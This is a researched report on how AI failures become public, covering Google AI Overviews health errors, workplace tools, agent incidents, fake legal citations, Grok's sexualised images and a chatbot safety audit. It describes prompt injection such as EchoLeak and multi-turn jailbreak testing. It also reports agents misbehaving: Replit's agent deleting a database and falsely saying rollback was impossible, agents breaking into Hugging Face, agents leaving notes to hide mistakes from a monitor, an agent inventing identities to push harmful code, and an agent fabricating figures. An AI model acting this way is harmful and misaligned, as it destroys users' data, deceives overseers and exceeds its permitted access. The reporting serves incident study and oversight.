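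Nobody outside Google knows what share of searches produce an AI Overview, and published estimates vary widely. Grossman and colleagues found AI Overviews on 51.5% of a sample of 5,000 queries from real users in December 2025. In March and April 2026, Xu and colleagues found them on 13.7% of 55,393 trending queries, roughly half of which concerned sport. The search analytics company Ahrefs examined 146 million results pages and found AI Overviews on 44.1% of medical queries, more than double its overall rate, which was therefore below about 22%.

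| Share of searches with an AI answer | Basis | Wrong answers per hour if 9% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Implied by the highest press figure | 51 million |
| 51.5% | Real users' queries (Grossman and colleagues) | 26 million |
| Below 22% | 146 million results pages (Ahrefs) | Below 11 million |
| 13.7% | Trending queries (Xu and colleagues) | 7 million |

The type of query makes an even bigger difference. In the trending sample, Google displayed an AI answer for 64.7% of queries that began with a question word and 9.5% of the others. Xu and colleagues suggest that people who type full questions, and so see more of these answers than people who type keywords, may also know less about the subject.

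If the error rate in ordinary searches were 3% instead of 9%, every figure in the table would be a third as large, and the lowest would be a little over 2 million an hour. Even that hourly figure is about twenty times the 100,000 wrong verdicts that the fact-checking bots on X may have given in eight months. Most of the search errors are presumably as harmless as the wrong year for a museum. The calculation roughly estimates how many false statements people receive, but it doesn't measure how many of them do damage.

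### Tests with children's accounts

Common Sense Media's assessment is more recent than Oumi's and closer to how children and teenagers search. Between May and July 2026, its researchers ran more than 2,600 tests from accounts set up for an 11-year-old and a 15-year-old. AI Overviews correctly answered 85% to 90% of questions with known answers, much the same as in Oumi's tests. On news from the previous few days, they were fully accurate about 75% of the time.

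The results were worse where a good answer depended on noticing that the user was in trouble. For 214 prompts that called for a helpline or a medical referral, AI Overviews supplied one 58% of the time. AI Mode, a separate chat feature within Google Search, did so 77% of the time. One reason for the gap is that AI Overviews treats every search as new. A tester searched for extreme weight-loss tips and then asked about a red mark on their knuckles. The AI Overview suggested eczema. AI Mode connected the two searches, recognised a sign of an eating disorder and urged the tester to get emergency care.

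A search answer is therefore less likely than a companion app to draw someone into a delusion over months, but it can miss a warning sign that only becomes clear over several searches. The two kinds of product are also merging. In May 2026, Google added a box to AI Overviews that takes the user directly into a conversation in AI Mode.

Google told Common Sense Media that it had made changes to address some of the prompts in the report. Common Sense Media did not check those changes before publication.

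### Glue on pizza and liver tests

Google introduced AI Overviews in the United States in mid-May 2024. Within days, people were sharing screenshots of answers that recommended putting glue on pizza and eating rocks. Value the Markets' *Google makes fixes to AI-generated search summaries after outlandish answers went viral* reports that some people also faked screenshots, which made the problem look worse than it was. Liz Reid, Google's head of search, acknowledged some odd and inaccurate answers. By the end of the month, Google had made more than a dozen technical changes and was showing AI answers for fewer kinds of queries.

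Usually only the person searching sees a search engine's answer, but these spread on social media because they were funny. Everyone knows that rocks are not food, so a screenshot needed no explanation.

In January 2026, The Guardian reported errors in the health answers given by Google's AI Overviews. Its journalists ran health searches and showed the answers to charities and medical experts. One answer told people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Pancreatic Cancer UK called this completely incorrect, because many patients need such foods to keep up enough weight for treatment. Another answer listed the pap test, which screens for cervical cancer, as a test for vaginal cancer. Search Engine Journal's *The Guardian: Google AI Overviews Gave Misleading Health Advice* covers the investigation and includes Google's response that many of the examples were "incomplete screenshots"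 and that the answers linked to reputable sources.

To most readers, the advice about fat would have sounded like ordinary healthy eating, but specialists had spotted it long before. Health charities compiled Patient Information Forum's *Google AI Search results & the Health Sector* after a meeting of 70 organisations in March 2025. It includes the pancreatic cancer answer and a misleading one about liver blood tests. It also records an answer that said The Lullaby Trust, a charity for safer infant sleep, had worked with a manufacturer on a baby bed. The charity had never worked with the company and could not find the claim anywhere online. The report is dated May 2025 but did not become public until January 2026, after the press had covered the story.

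A check against sources can miss errors like the one in the liver answer. The answer listed normal values, and Google's clinicians concluded that in many instances the information they reviewed was not inaccurate and good websites supported it. The British Liver Trust objected to what the answer left out. Normal ranges vary with sex, age and ethnicity, and some people with serious liver disease have normal results, so a patient who compared their own numbers with the list might wrongly decide to skip a follow-up appointment. Xu and colleagues found that sources supported 94.8% of the claims in health answers, the highest share for any topic, but checking claims one by one cannot detect a missing warning.

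### Removing answers query by query

After The Guardian's report, Google stopped showing AI Overviews for "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" and for the same question about "liver function tests". The Independent reported in *Google removes multiple AI health summaries* that slightly different searches, including "lft reference range", still produced them. Google said it was also reviewing those. It would not comment on individual removals, but said it also works on broader improvements when answers lack context.

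A removal of this kind applies to only one wording of a question, and people can ask about the same subject in hundreds of ways. British Liver Trust (2026) welcomed the change but warned that a differently phrased question might still bring up a misleading answer. The charity cannot easily find out which phrasings do, because the answer to the same question may change from good to bad within a day.

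People and businesses named in an AI answer can take Google to court. According to Forrester, two German courts had treated AI answers as the platform's own speech by October 2026, and *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers* (Bonk, 2026) reports a ruling from June. But a patient who reads a misleading list of blood values may never realize that it is misleading.

Google's summary treated primary and secondary progressive multiple sclerosis as successive stages of the disease, although they are separate diagnoses with different treatments. The MS Society, a British charity for people with the disease, published a web page that answered the exact question, and the summary then changed to the correct answer. Germain used the same technique to get himself described as a champion hot-dog eater. It worked for the charity because the charity knew which question to answer,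 but it had found the error only by chance.

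## Tools used inside organisations

An AI Overview can mislead its reader, but some workplace AI systems can also open people's email and delete their files. Microsoft 365 Copilot searches a company's messages and documents to answer employees' questions. Coding agents, which write and run software with little supervision, may hold passwords for the servers that store customers' records. When one of these tools fails, an employee or administrator is usually the first to notice, and they have good reasons to keep quiet. The public mainly hears about failures that an outsider could see or that someone wanted to publicise.

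### What access changes

A workplace assistant usually searches everything the user has permission to open. This is often more than anyone intended, because people share a folder with the whole company and then forget about it. A spreadsheet of salaries can sit in such a folder for years without doing harm. Once an assistant can search that folder, an employee who asks what managers earn may get an answer from the spreadsheet. The answer is correct and the software has respected the permissions, so nothing registers as an error, and nobody tells the managers.

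Documents can also contain instructions. A language model receives its instructions and the documents it reads as one continuous text, and it cannot reliably distinguish which parts to follow. An outsider can exploit this by emailing an employee instructions meant for the assistant. If the assistant later retrieves the email during another task, it may follow them. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Strangers' posts on X can make Grok repeat falsehoods in much the same way, but an assistant inside a company can also leak confidential files.

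An agent that works in company software can do anything its login allows. The damage from one mistaken command therefore depends heavily on decisions people made earlier, such as whether to let the agent reach live data and where to keep the backups. A deleted database is hard to overlook, but if an agent enters the wrong amount on 50 of 10,000 invoices, the accounts still look normal, and a customer may be the first to notice.

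Written work can go wrong without any special access, as it did when an invented football match got into the West Midlands Police report. Spot checks often miss such mistakes. Suppose a report has 100 references, five of them invented, and a reviewer looks up ten at random. The chance that the reviewer picks none of the five is

(90 × 89 × 88 × 87 × 86) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ≈ 0.58

so the report will probably pass. A specialist might spot an unfamiliar title by a well-known colleague at once, but specialists in the subject seldom see a company's internal documents.

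Mistakes found inside an organisation may go unreported. The person who finds one may have caused it, and the employer may owe its clients confidentiality or worry about losing them. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting security incidents that involve AI agents, adds that organisations may under-report because they fear exposing intellectual property. It supports this by analogy with the treaty against biological weapons, not with measurements.

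### Customers who went public

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, was building an application with Replit, whose AI agent writes and runs code. On 18 July he told his many followers on X that the agent had deleted his entire database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change anything.

According to Fortune (2025), the agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data by rolling back to an earlier state. Lemkin tried anyway and recovered the data. If he had believed the agent, its false statement could have done more lasting damage than the deletion.

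Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied on X that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible". The company began automatically separating test and live databases, improved its rollback system, and added a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. The Stack reports that the team worked on the fixes over the weekend. The AI Incident Database also lists the case, with five reports. An unknown customer who sent the same complaint to Replit's support desk might have got the data back too, but probably nobody else would have heard about it.

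Nine months later, in April 2026, a coding agent (Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6) deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS with a single command to Railway, the company that hosted the data. PocketOS is a small company whose software car rental firms use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder published a long account the next day (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*).

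Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the model, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. Railway accepted the command without asking for confirmation and kept the backups on the same storage volume as the live data. The agent had been working on a test system, but its access credentials let it reach the live one. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), a short summary in its monitor, mentions a 30-hour outage and attributes the deletion to an agent that misinterpreted a routine task. Crane's complaint about the backups is more useful than that explanation for preventing a repeat.

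Crane had little to gain from silence, since his customers already knew their bookings had vanished. He and Lemkin could each blame a supplier. A company whose own administrator had switched off a safeguard would have less reason to publicise the failure.

### Flaws that researchers and vendors disclosed

Security researchers have long reported software flaws privately and published them once the supplier has a fix. As a result, some workplace AI failures become public before anyone is known to have been harmed. In January 2025 the research group Aim Labs told Microsoft about EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could send text that made Copilot pass them private company data, without the victim clicking on anything. Willison (2025) noted the public announcement on 11 June, by which time Microsoft had rolled out the fix.

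Willison had seen the same pattern in about a dozen products. In his analysis, a system is at risk whenever it has access to private data, reads text an attacker can write, and can send data out. An assistant that reads email needs the first two to do its job, so the supplier has to be very careful about how it can send data out.

An assessment in the public vulnerability record, GCVE (2025), listed no exploitation three days after the announcement. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because the victim of a successful attack might have had nothing to notice. Vulnerability records list flaws that researchers found, whether or not those flaws ever did harm.

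Another Copilot failure became public through a Microsoft notice to customers' administrators. Companies can label an email "confidential" and set a rule that keeps Copilot from using anything with that label. In early 2026 the rule stopped working for emails in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) reports that customers told Microsoft about the problem on 21 January. Microsoft's notice is dated 3 February, and a week later Microsoft added that a fix was reaching customers.

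The specialist who wrote that article runs an affected system but did not notice the problem until a reader pointed it out, by which time the fix had arrived. Employees have no reason to complain when a safeguard of this kind fails, because Copilot gives them a useful summary of the email instead of declining to discuss it.

Public copies of Microsoft's notice do not give the number of customers or emails affected, or the date the fault began, according to TechInformed. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* points out that sent messages often contain the earlier emails in a thread, so Copilot presumably read some incoming mail as well. The OECD monitor's entry, *Microsoft Copilot AI Bug Exposes Confidential Emails by Bypassing Security Controls* (2026), states that the fault led to privacy breaches. But the two folders hold a user's own messages,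 so the fault may mainly have let Copilot process text that the company had barred it from processing, rather than let employees read one another's mail.

### A report with invented sources

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the computer system that enforces welfare recipients' obligations. The contract was worth about A$440,000 (CFO Dive). The department published the final report in July 2025. Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at Sydney University, noticed errors in it and alerted the media, and a revised version later replaced it (Fortune, 2025).

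Letters that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations released under freedom of information law show that a journalist sent the department a list of problems on 22 August. The report cited two works attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, on a total of six pages, and she had confirmed that neither existed. She had written blog posts with similar titles. Another reference gave the wrong title for a real article by Terry Carney. According to the journalist, the article argued against the kind of system that Deloitte had cited it to support. The department asked Deloitte for an answer by the end of the day.

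Deloitte apologised at once but described the errors as badly transcribed citations. In a letter on 2 September to the Department of Finance, which was not the client, Deloitte said that its staff had used generative AI to format citations and summarise a court case, and that this had probably contributed to the errors. It also said that the client knew the cause. Tania Rishniw, a senior official at the client department, replied on 8 September that Deloitte had never told the department that AI was responsible. She demanded that Deloitte return the final payment of A$97,587.11, just over a fifth of the contract's original value.

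The client had agreed to some use of AI, for analysing computer code. In its covering letter for the corrected report, Deloitte said it had added this agreed use to the section on methods. It also listed corrections to the citations and the court summary, but did not mention that staff had used AI for those parts too. In October the firm's chief executive apologised and admitted that staff had not followed "appropriate review and oversight processes" (Deloitte (2025)).

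Deloitte maintained that the report's findings and recommendations still stood. Corrections continued after the apology, and the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' page for the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) lists a further corrected version dated 3 February 2026, seven months after the original.

Someone who knew the academic literature found the errors because the government had published the report on its website. Consultants write many reports that only the client sees. The officials who received this one had expected "the highest level of quality assurance", and they evidently did not notice the invented books before publication.

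### Opponents, judges and a tribunal

A court filing gets closer scrutiny than almost any other document an organisation produces. The other side has the skill and the motive to check it, and a fabricated precedent is easy to expose because anyone can look up whether the case exists. If the judge writes about it, the failure enters a public record that the firm cannot withdraw.

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, has collected such decisions since April 2025. His database contained 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). The AI Incident Database had recorded only 1,460 incidents of all kinds by the spring. Lawyers probably don't account for most AI failures, so the difference mainly shows that errors are much more visible when they reach a judge.

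Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, is largely limited to decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. It excludes errors that the other side spotted and the lawyer quietly corrected. Most entries do not concern organisations, because they involve people who represented themselves, as Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 587 American entries involving lawyers in October and 885 involving people without one.

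The database does not identify the AI tool in 466 of those 587 lawyer entries. A lawyer may have used a private chatbot, a search answer or a research product that the firm pays for, and the court often does not find out which. Some of the identified tools are products made for lawyers. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research systems of this kind, although newer versions may do better.

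The number of cases fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by late November. Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools, and he told Robert that there are not that many cases, all things considered. Some recent decisions may not have reached him yet. Lawyers' errors diverged from the total over the longer term. Vaquill counted 361 American entries involving lawyers by mid-October 2026, up from 207 in all of 2025.

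Opposing lawyers expose only some kinds of AI error. Hicks describes mistakes that range from fake cases to arguments that subtly hurt the client. An opposing lawyer will point out an invented precedent but has no reason to mention that the software left out the client's best argument. Better models could therefore reduce the number of recorded incidents while leaving many of the errors that matter most to clients.

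Similar cases have reached British courts. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) had listed 100 confirmed or suspected cases by late October. One involved the Crown Prosecution Service, which brings most criminal prosecutions in England and Wales. A senior prosecutor cited a case that did not exist, and two High Court judges called her explanation unsatisfactory. The reference came from an AI answer during an internet search, according to a Guardian report quoted in the blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026). The error became public because the prosecutor repeated it in court.

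Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) summarises a Guardian report on at least 25 cases from that year. In one, the problem was the prompt rather than an invented source. A police officer gave Copilot a transcript of a mother's interviews and asked for a victim statement moving enough to secure the highest possible sentence. The Court of Appeal said that no officer should ever prepare a witness statement this way. A judge who didn't know about the prompt would have had little reason to doubt that the words were the mother's own.

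Customers can also take an organisation to court over its failures. In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for travel after a death in the family. It replied that customers could apply for the discount after buying a ticket, but the airline's policy didn't allow this. Air Canada refused the refund, and Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) the tribunal ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The tribunal understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected that argument.

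Moffatt had a financial loss and a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. If an Air Canada employee had asked an internal assistant the same question and passed on the answer by phone, Moffatt would have had no screenshot, and the airline might have attributed the mistake to the employee.

### Agents that reached other companies' systems

The best-documented agent failures of 2026 happened inside AI developers and test laboratories. Some became public because the agents left the organisation's own network and broke into someone else's. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that the company did not know which model was behind the attack. OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July and announced this the next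 day.

*Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) reconstructs the earlier history from published documents. In May, agents in training at OpenAI began leaving one another messages in an internal store of software packages. By 26 May they had found a way to reach the internet from it. An OpenAI team noticed problematic behaviour in late May and reported it, but the company did not respond adequately. On 4 July the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which erased the messages, but within four days agents were using it to communicate again. The break-in at Hugging Face began on 10 July, about six weeks after the team's first warning.

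Hugging Face also had early evidence. Its security software combined the first signals into a recognisable attack but rated the alert too low to call out the staff on duty. At both companies, systems or people had detected signs of trouble, but the warning did not lead to the right response.

Prompted by OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs, according to Fortune (2026), and found three in which Claude models had gained access to real organisations' systems during security exercises. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) announced the results on 30 July. Two of the three organisations told Anthropic that they had not noticed the intrusions, PBS reports. The search had missed some transcripts, which Anthropic found in August while preparing material for METR, an outside evaluator. They contained a fourth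 incident, from January.

There were three known incidents in 141,006 runs, so someone who read 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 2% chance of seeing one. Anthropic had kept the records for months but apparently had no reason to search them for such incidents until another company's disclosure.

In July the UK's AI Security Institute ran 122 security tests with internet access on and the developers' security filters off. In ten of the tests, agents took a total of 19 actions that the testers had not authorised. In the most serious case, an agent invented several identities to try to persuade the maintainer of a real software project to accept harmful code, but the maintainer refused. This is one of the few cases where outsiders know both the number of runs and the number that went wrong, but the rate of about 8% comes from deliberately permissive tests and doesn't apply to an ordinary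 office.

Outside researchers sometimes find agents' activity in public data. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, searched public records of web scans and found agents that had probed data providers for weaknesses when a normal request failed. The targets included a university library and an Australian health agency. None of the attempts succeeded, so the targets might never have mentioned them.

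Lemieux and Abouzeid coded 18 incidents from this period and identified only one as the work of an agent in ordinary deployment. That agent published a post attacking a volunteer who had rejected its code. Almost all the other incidents come from training, testing or simulations. The PocketOS deletion is not on their list. They warn that the list includes only incidents that someone observed and disclosed, so it cannot show how common such behaviour is. AI developers are unusually likely to observe and disclose incidents, because they study their agents' transcripts and publish research about them. An insurance company or a hospital that uses the same models has much less reason to do so.

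### Known inside, absent outside

Organisations are often better equipped to notice their own AI failures than a person alone with a chatbot, so this thin public record doesn't show that they miss them. An employer can log every request, restrict which files an assistant may open, and make a named person responsible for each tool. After the July intrusion, Hugging Face had a record of more than 17,000 events and used AI to reconstruct what happened in hours, a task that would normally have taken days. A company with records like these might find and fix a fault the same day without any outsider knowing.

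Anthropic has published an example from inside the company, in which an employee's agent started further agents under old instructions that bypassed permission checks, and one of them deleted other jobs, probably unintentionally. The incident seems to have harmed nobody outside the company, so the public would probably not know about it if Anthropic had not published it. Journalists might have ignored it even if they had heard about it. *Scheming in the wild* argues that databases built on news are especially likely to miss technical incidents that do not result in death. Mengesha and colleagues add that the great majority of AI deployments fall outside any incident-reporting scheme.

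Logs are most useful for failures that leave a distinctive trace, such as a deleted database or a file sent to the wrong address, but someone still has to check them. During the training of one OpenAI model, agents used notes to instruct their later selves to conceal mistakes. A monitor that checked 20% of samples caught this only after six weeks. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* concludes that automated detection is necessary but cannot reliably find every incident.

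A plausible error is harder to find in a log, because the entry looks the same whether the answer was right or wrong. In May 2026 an OpenAI model failed to get some county earnings figures, then supplied nine values that it described as copied from a chart on a website. Checking only that the agent had finished the job would not have revealed the error. Someone had to compare its answer with what it had retrieved.

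Employers also cannot log work that staff do in private accounts. In 2025 the University of Melbourne and KPMG, a consulting firm that sells advice on AI, published a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Of the employees who answered, 57% said they hid their use of AI and presented its output as their own, and 56% said they had made mistakes at work because of AI. These figures are self-reported, and the mistakes could be as small as a wrong date in an email. But even a careful employer would have trouble tracing such a mistake to AI if the employee had hidden using it.

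## The same model on different surfaces

A company's document assistant and a bot on X differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell how much the surface accounts for the difference in their failures. Grok's image editing allows a closer comparison. In the winter of 2025–26, people could alter a photograph with closely related xAI systems by tagging Grok in a public reply on X, opening the Grok tab inside X, or using Grok's separate app or website. The public replies set off an international scandal, and X restricted them within about two weeks. The app and website could produce much more explicit images, and still did after the restrictions on X took effect.

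### From a private feature to a public flood

xAI had offered sexual content in private for months before the scandal. In August 2025 it gave Grok Imagine, its image and video generator, a "Spicy" setting for adult material. According to PetaPixel's *xAI’s Grok AI Lets Users Create ‘Spicy’ NSFW Images and Videos* (2025), the generator generally allowed pictures of real people, with some additional restrictions, and users were finding it slightly tricky to get nudity in videos. Technology sites covered the launch, but governments did not open investigations until people began using Grok in a similar way on X.

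Over the following months, users increasingly asked the public bot to undress people in photographs, and the requests escalated throughout December, according to *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from the European non-profit AI Forensics. On 31 December, Elon Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini and another of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body on it. In *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) used data from an analytics company to count the images Grok posted before and after. In the nine days before Musk's posts, it posted 311,762 images. From 31 December to 8 January it posted more than 4.4 million, about 14 times as many, or roughly 340 a minute.

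Most people who tagged Grok did so under someone else's post. Bouchaud (2026), in *Grok Unleashed*, the first AI Forensics report on the episode, collected 50,000 posts that mentioned the bot between 25 December and 1 January. Of these, 95.3% were replies, and in 97.5% of cases the person tagging Grok had not written the original post. Some teenagers posted pictures of themselves and asked Grok for something harmless, such as showing them as a ballerina. Other users then asked for degrading or sexual versions in the same thread, and Grok produced them.

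When Grok altered a woman's photograph in this way, she, her friends and anyone else who read the thread could find the result directly below her own post. On 5 January one woman demanded the immediate deletion of a sexualised image of herself, writing that she had not given permission.

The company's own usage figures may have made the episode look like a success, since someone who looked only at traffic could not have distinguished a wave of abuse from a popular new feature. X's head of product announced on 6 January that the site had just had its highest engagement ever, without mentioning the images. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* counted at least 30 posts on 7 and 8 January in which Musk celebrated Grok's user numbers and features.

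X first restricted Grok's image creation on 8 January (9 January in some reports), limiting it to people who paid for certain premium features. About a week later, X said that nobody could use Grok's account on the platform to make images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits.

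### Three measurements of the images on X

Grok posted the images publicly, so outsiders could collect them in bulk during the episode. Three organisations did so and got quite different percentages.

| Who measured | Images examined | Dates | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The New York Times (Conger and colleagues) | 525,000 | 1–7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
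| Center for Countering Digital Hate | Random sample of 20,000 | 29 December–8 January | Anyone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual | 65% |
| AI Forensics (Bouchaud) | 20,000 | 25 December–1 January | Anyone in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini | 53% |

The Times used one AI model to find images that contained women and a second to judge whether they were sexual. Reporters then checked a selection by hand. The newspaper's estimate of 1.8 million is 41% of all 4.4 million images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, also used AI to help classify images. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces CCDH's table, which lists 12,995 sexualised images in the sample and CCDH's extrapolated estimate of about 3 million out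 of 4.6 million. CCDH covered 11 days, two more than the Times. Bouchaud had Google's Gemini answer a set of questions about each image and confirmed the main fractions by hand on 100 images.

Much of the difference between the three figures comes from counting different people. In Bouchaud's sample, 81% of those in minimal attire appeared to be women, so women in minimal attire made up about 43% of all images (0.53 × 0.81), close to the Times's 41%. The CCDH figure is higher partly because it includes men and fully dressed people in sexual poses.

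None of the definitions depends on consent. Musk's picture of himself in a bikini would count under two of them, as would a bikini picture of a person who does not exist. Some women presumably appear in many of the 3 million images, so the number of victims is probably lower. The counts also leave out some abuse. AI Forensics gives the example of an image that removes a Muslim woman's hijab, which can violate her privacy without showing anything a classifier would label as revealing.

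Chance matters little for the overall CCDH percentage. With a random sample of 20,000, it adds an uncertainty of about 0.7 percentage points either way, far less than the effect of changing the definition. The estimate for children is much less certain. CCDH identified 101 sexualised images of children, and each one stands for about 231 in the full set:

101 × 231 ≈ 23,000

Normal chance variation could have put 82 or 123 such images in the sample, which would have made the estimate about 19,000 or 28,000. Judging someone's age from an artificial picture adds more error. Bouchaud manually reviewed the images of people who looked 18 or younger and found 30 that showed girls or young women in minimal attire. That is less than a third of CCDH's count from a sample of the same size, although the dates and definitions differ.

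All three shares also depend on both what people requested and what Grok would generate. The researchers counted only finished images, so refused requests are not in the denominator. If people had switched to requesting other kinds of images, the share of sexualised images would have fallen without any change to the system.

The same problem affects the evidence that X fixed the bot. When AI Forensics looked again on 13 and 14 January, fewer than 10% of the images showed people in minimal attire, which it took as a sign that X had introduced some safeguards. But X announced its wider block only around the end of that period, while the limit to paying users had been in force for several days. Verified users, who have paying accounts, made 22% of the images before the limit and virtually all of them afterwards.

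In principle, the change in users could explain the whole drop. Suppose that 10% of verified users' images had shown minimal attire all along, compared with 65% of everyone else's. The overall share before the limit would have been

0.22 × 10% + 0.78 × 65% ≈ 53%

which is what Bouchaud measured. Excluding everyone else would then have reduced it to 10% even if Grok's filters had stayed the same. It seems unlikely that paying users were so much more restrained, and X may have tightened its filters before announcing them. To find out, researchers would have had to send the bot the same requests before and after.

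### Grok's app and website

Grok's app and website had video generation that the bot on X lacked. In January, WIRED's *Grok Is Generating Sexual Content Far More Graphic Than What's on X* reviewed material hosted on the website and found extremely graphic and sometimes violent sexual images and videos, some of which appeared to show minors. AI Forensics analysed about 2,000 Grok conversations and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. It reported suspected images of minors to the French authorities.

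That "overwhelming majority" is not comparable with the 53% on X. Bouchaud collected images from the feed without filtering for content. Outsiders can usually see a private product's output only if a user shares it or it becomes public in some other way, and people may be more likely to share extreme material. Only xAI could draw a random sample of everything its app produced.

In Business Insider's *Behind Grok's sexy settings, workers review explicit and disturbing content*, several xAI workers said they had encountered sexually explicit content, including AI-generated images of child abuse. So a provider can see private output, but its workers can alert the public only by talking to a journalist, probably at some risk to their jobs.

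X's January block did not extend to the Grok app or website. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* noted that the app reportedly still undressed real people after X restricted the feature. Reuters reporters tested the Grok chatbot from mid-January with photographs of themselves and one another, and still got sexualised images in most attempts, even when they said the person pictured had not consented.

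In June 2026, WIRED reviewed hundreds of public links to Grok's website and found dozens of sexualised images and videos of real women, including celebrities and a member of Congress. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reports that some of the links had appeared on X only days earlier. xAI and X did not answer questions about the material, but it soon disappeared from the website, and X removed the corresponding posts. The website keeps creations private by default and hides when users made them, so WIRED could not easily tell whether a particular image or video predated the new safeguards.

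This correction was as narrow as Google's removal of health answers one query at a time. It dealt with the links that journalists had found and may have missed similar images that nobody had shared.

There was also some evidence of wider improvement. Researchers told WIRED that filters introduced since January seemed to have reduced the number of images that undressed real people, and fewer such images were appearing on X. Users of Reddit and deepfake forums were complaining about the tighter moderation. Their complaints are useful evidence because frustrated users are among the few outsiders who repeatedly test a private product's limits. But people were also getting around the filters by describing what they wanted indirectly.

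Canada's privacy commissioner concluded that xAI had broken the law by launching the tool without appropriate safeguards. xAI said it had since made technical changes and added proactive checks, but the commissioner found that it had not shown that they worked. AI Forensics had measured the change on X within days by counting posts, but for images that nobody posts, a regulator depends much more on evidence from the company.

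### How far the Grok comparison goes

The episode is good evidence that a public feed makes some failures much easier to discover and measure. The people in the photographs could see the images, and researchers could collect them without help from xAI. The episode is also fairly good evidence that X made its first repairs in response to the publicity, because it restricted the public bot while leaving more explicit tools available elsewhere.

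It does not show that the private products did more harm, or that privacy made their output more explicit. The bot on X and Grok Imagine had different features and may have used different models or filters. People who chose an app with an adult setting probably also had different aims than people who joined a joke or a pile-on in a thread. Some of the app's users were making pictures of imaginary adults, which Musk said Grok was supposed to allow within the limits of an R-rated film.

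The harm also differs between the surfaces. A bikini picture under a woman's own post can humiliate her in front of people she knows, even though it is far less explicit than a video on Grok's website. She may never learn of a private video if its maker keeps it to himself, but she also has no chance to object before he sends it to someone else. Counts of images and videos don't measure these differences. According to the Times, Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual content, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. At its average rate in early January, Grok posted that many sexualised images of women on X in a little over five hours, but most of them were much milder than the forum's videos.

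Journalists examined Grok's website in January at least partly because of the outcry over X, and WIRED's June investigation followed a promise that xAI had made in response to that outcry. Without the public bot, the private material might have received much less attention. There is also no count of how many people moved from X to the app once the bot began to refuse them, so the fall in abuse on X is an upper limit on how much abuse the restrictions prevented, assuming they caused all of the fall.

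### The same attack through an app and an API

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by sending the same requests to a company's consumer app and to its API, the interface that developers use. In *Online Harms AI Audit*, Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026) tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude both ways for a Canadian bill that would regulate chatbots. They tested Meta AI only through its website because it had no public API at the time.

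In each test, a language model acted as a determined user. It began with a harmless question and gradually steered the conversation towards one of ten harmful goals, such as encouraging a child to self-harm or inciting violence. A second model, from a company outside the test, scored each reply from 0 to 1. Refusals scored 0, and more convincing and specific replies scored higher. An attack succeeded if any reply scored at least 0.75. Every system faced 60 attacks, with three attempts at each goal in each of two languages.

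| Product | Successful attacks through the API | Successful attacks through the app or website |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 62% | 38% |
| Gemini | 62% | 67% |
| Claude | 2% | about 7% |
| Meta AI | – | 5% |

(The figure for Claude's app is what remains after subtracting the other results from the audit's total of 145 successes in 420 attacks.)

The company mattered more than the surface. Nearly all attacks on Claude failed on both surfaces, and most attacks on Gemini succeeded on both. With 60 attacks each, the small differences between surfaces for Gemini and Claude could easily be chance. Meta AI did well because a filter blocked harmful requests before the model could respond, although Steel and colleagues call this approach blunt.

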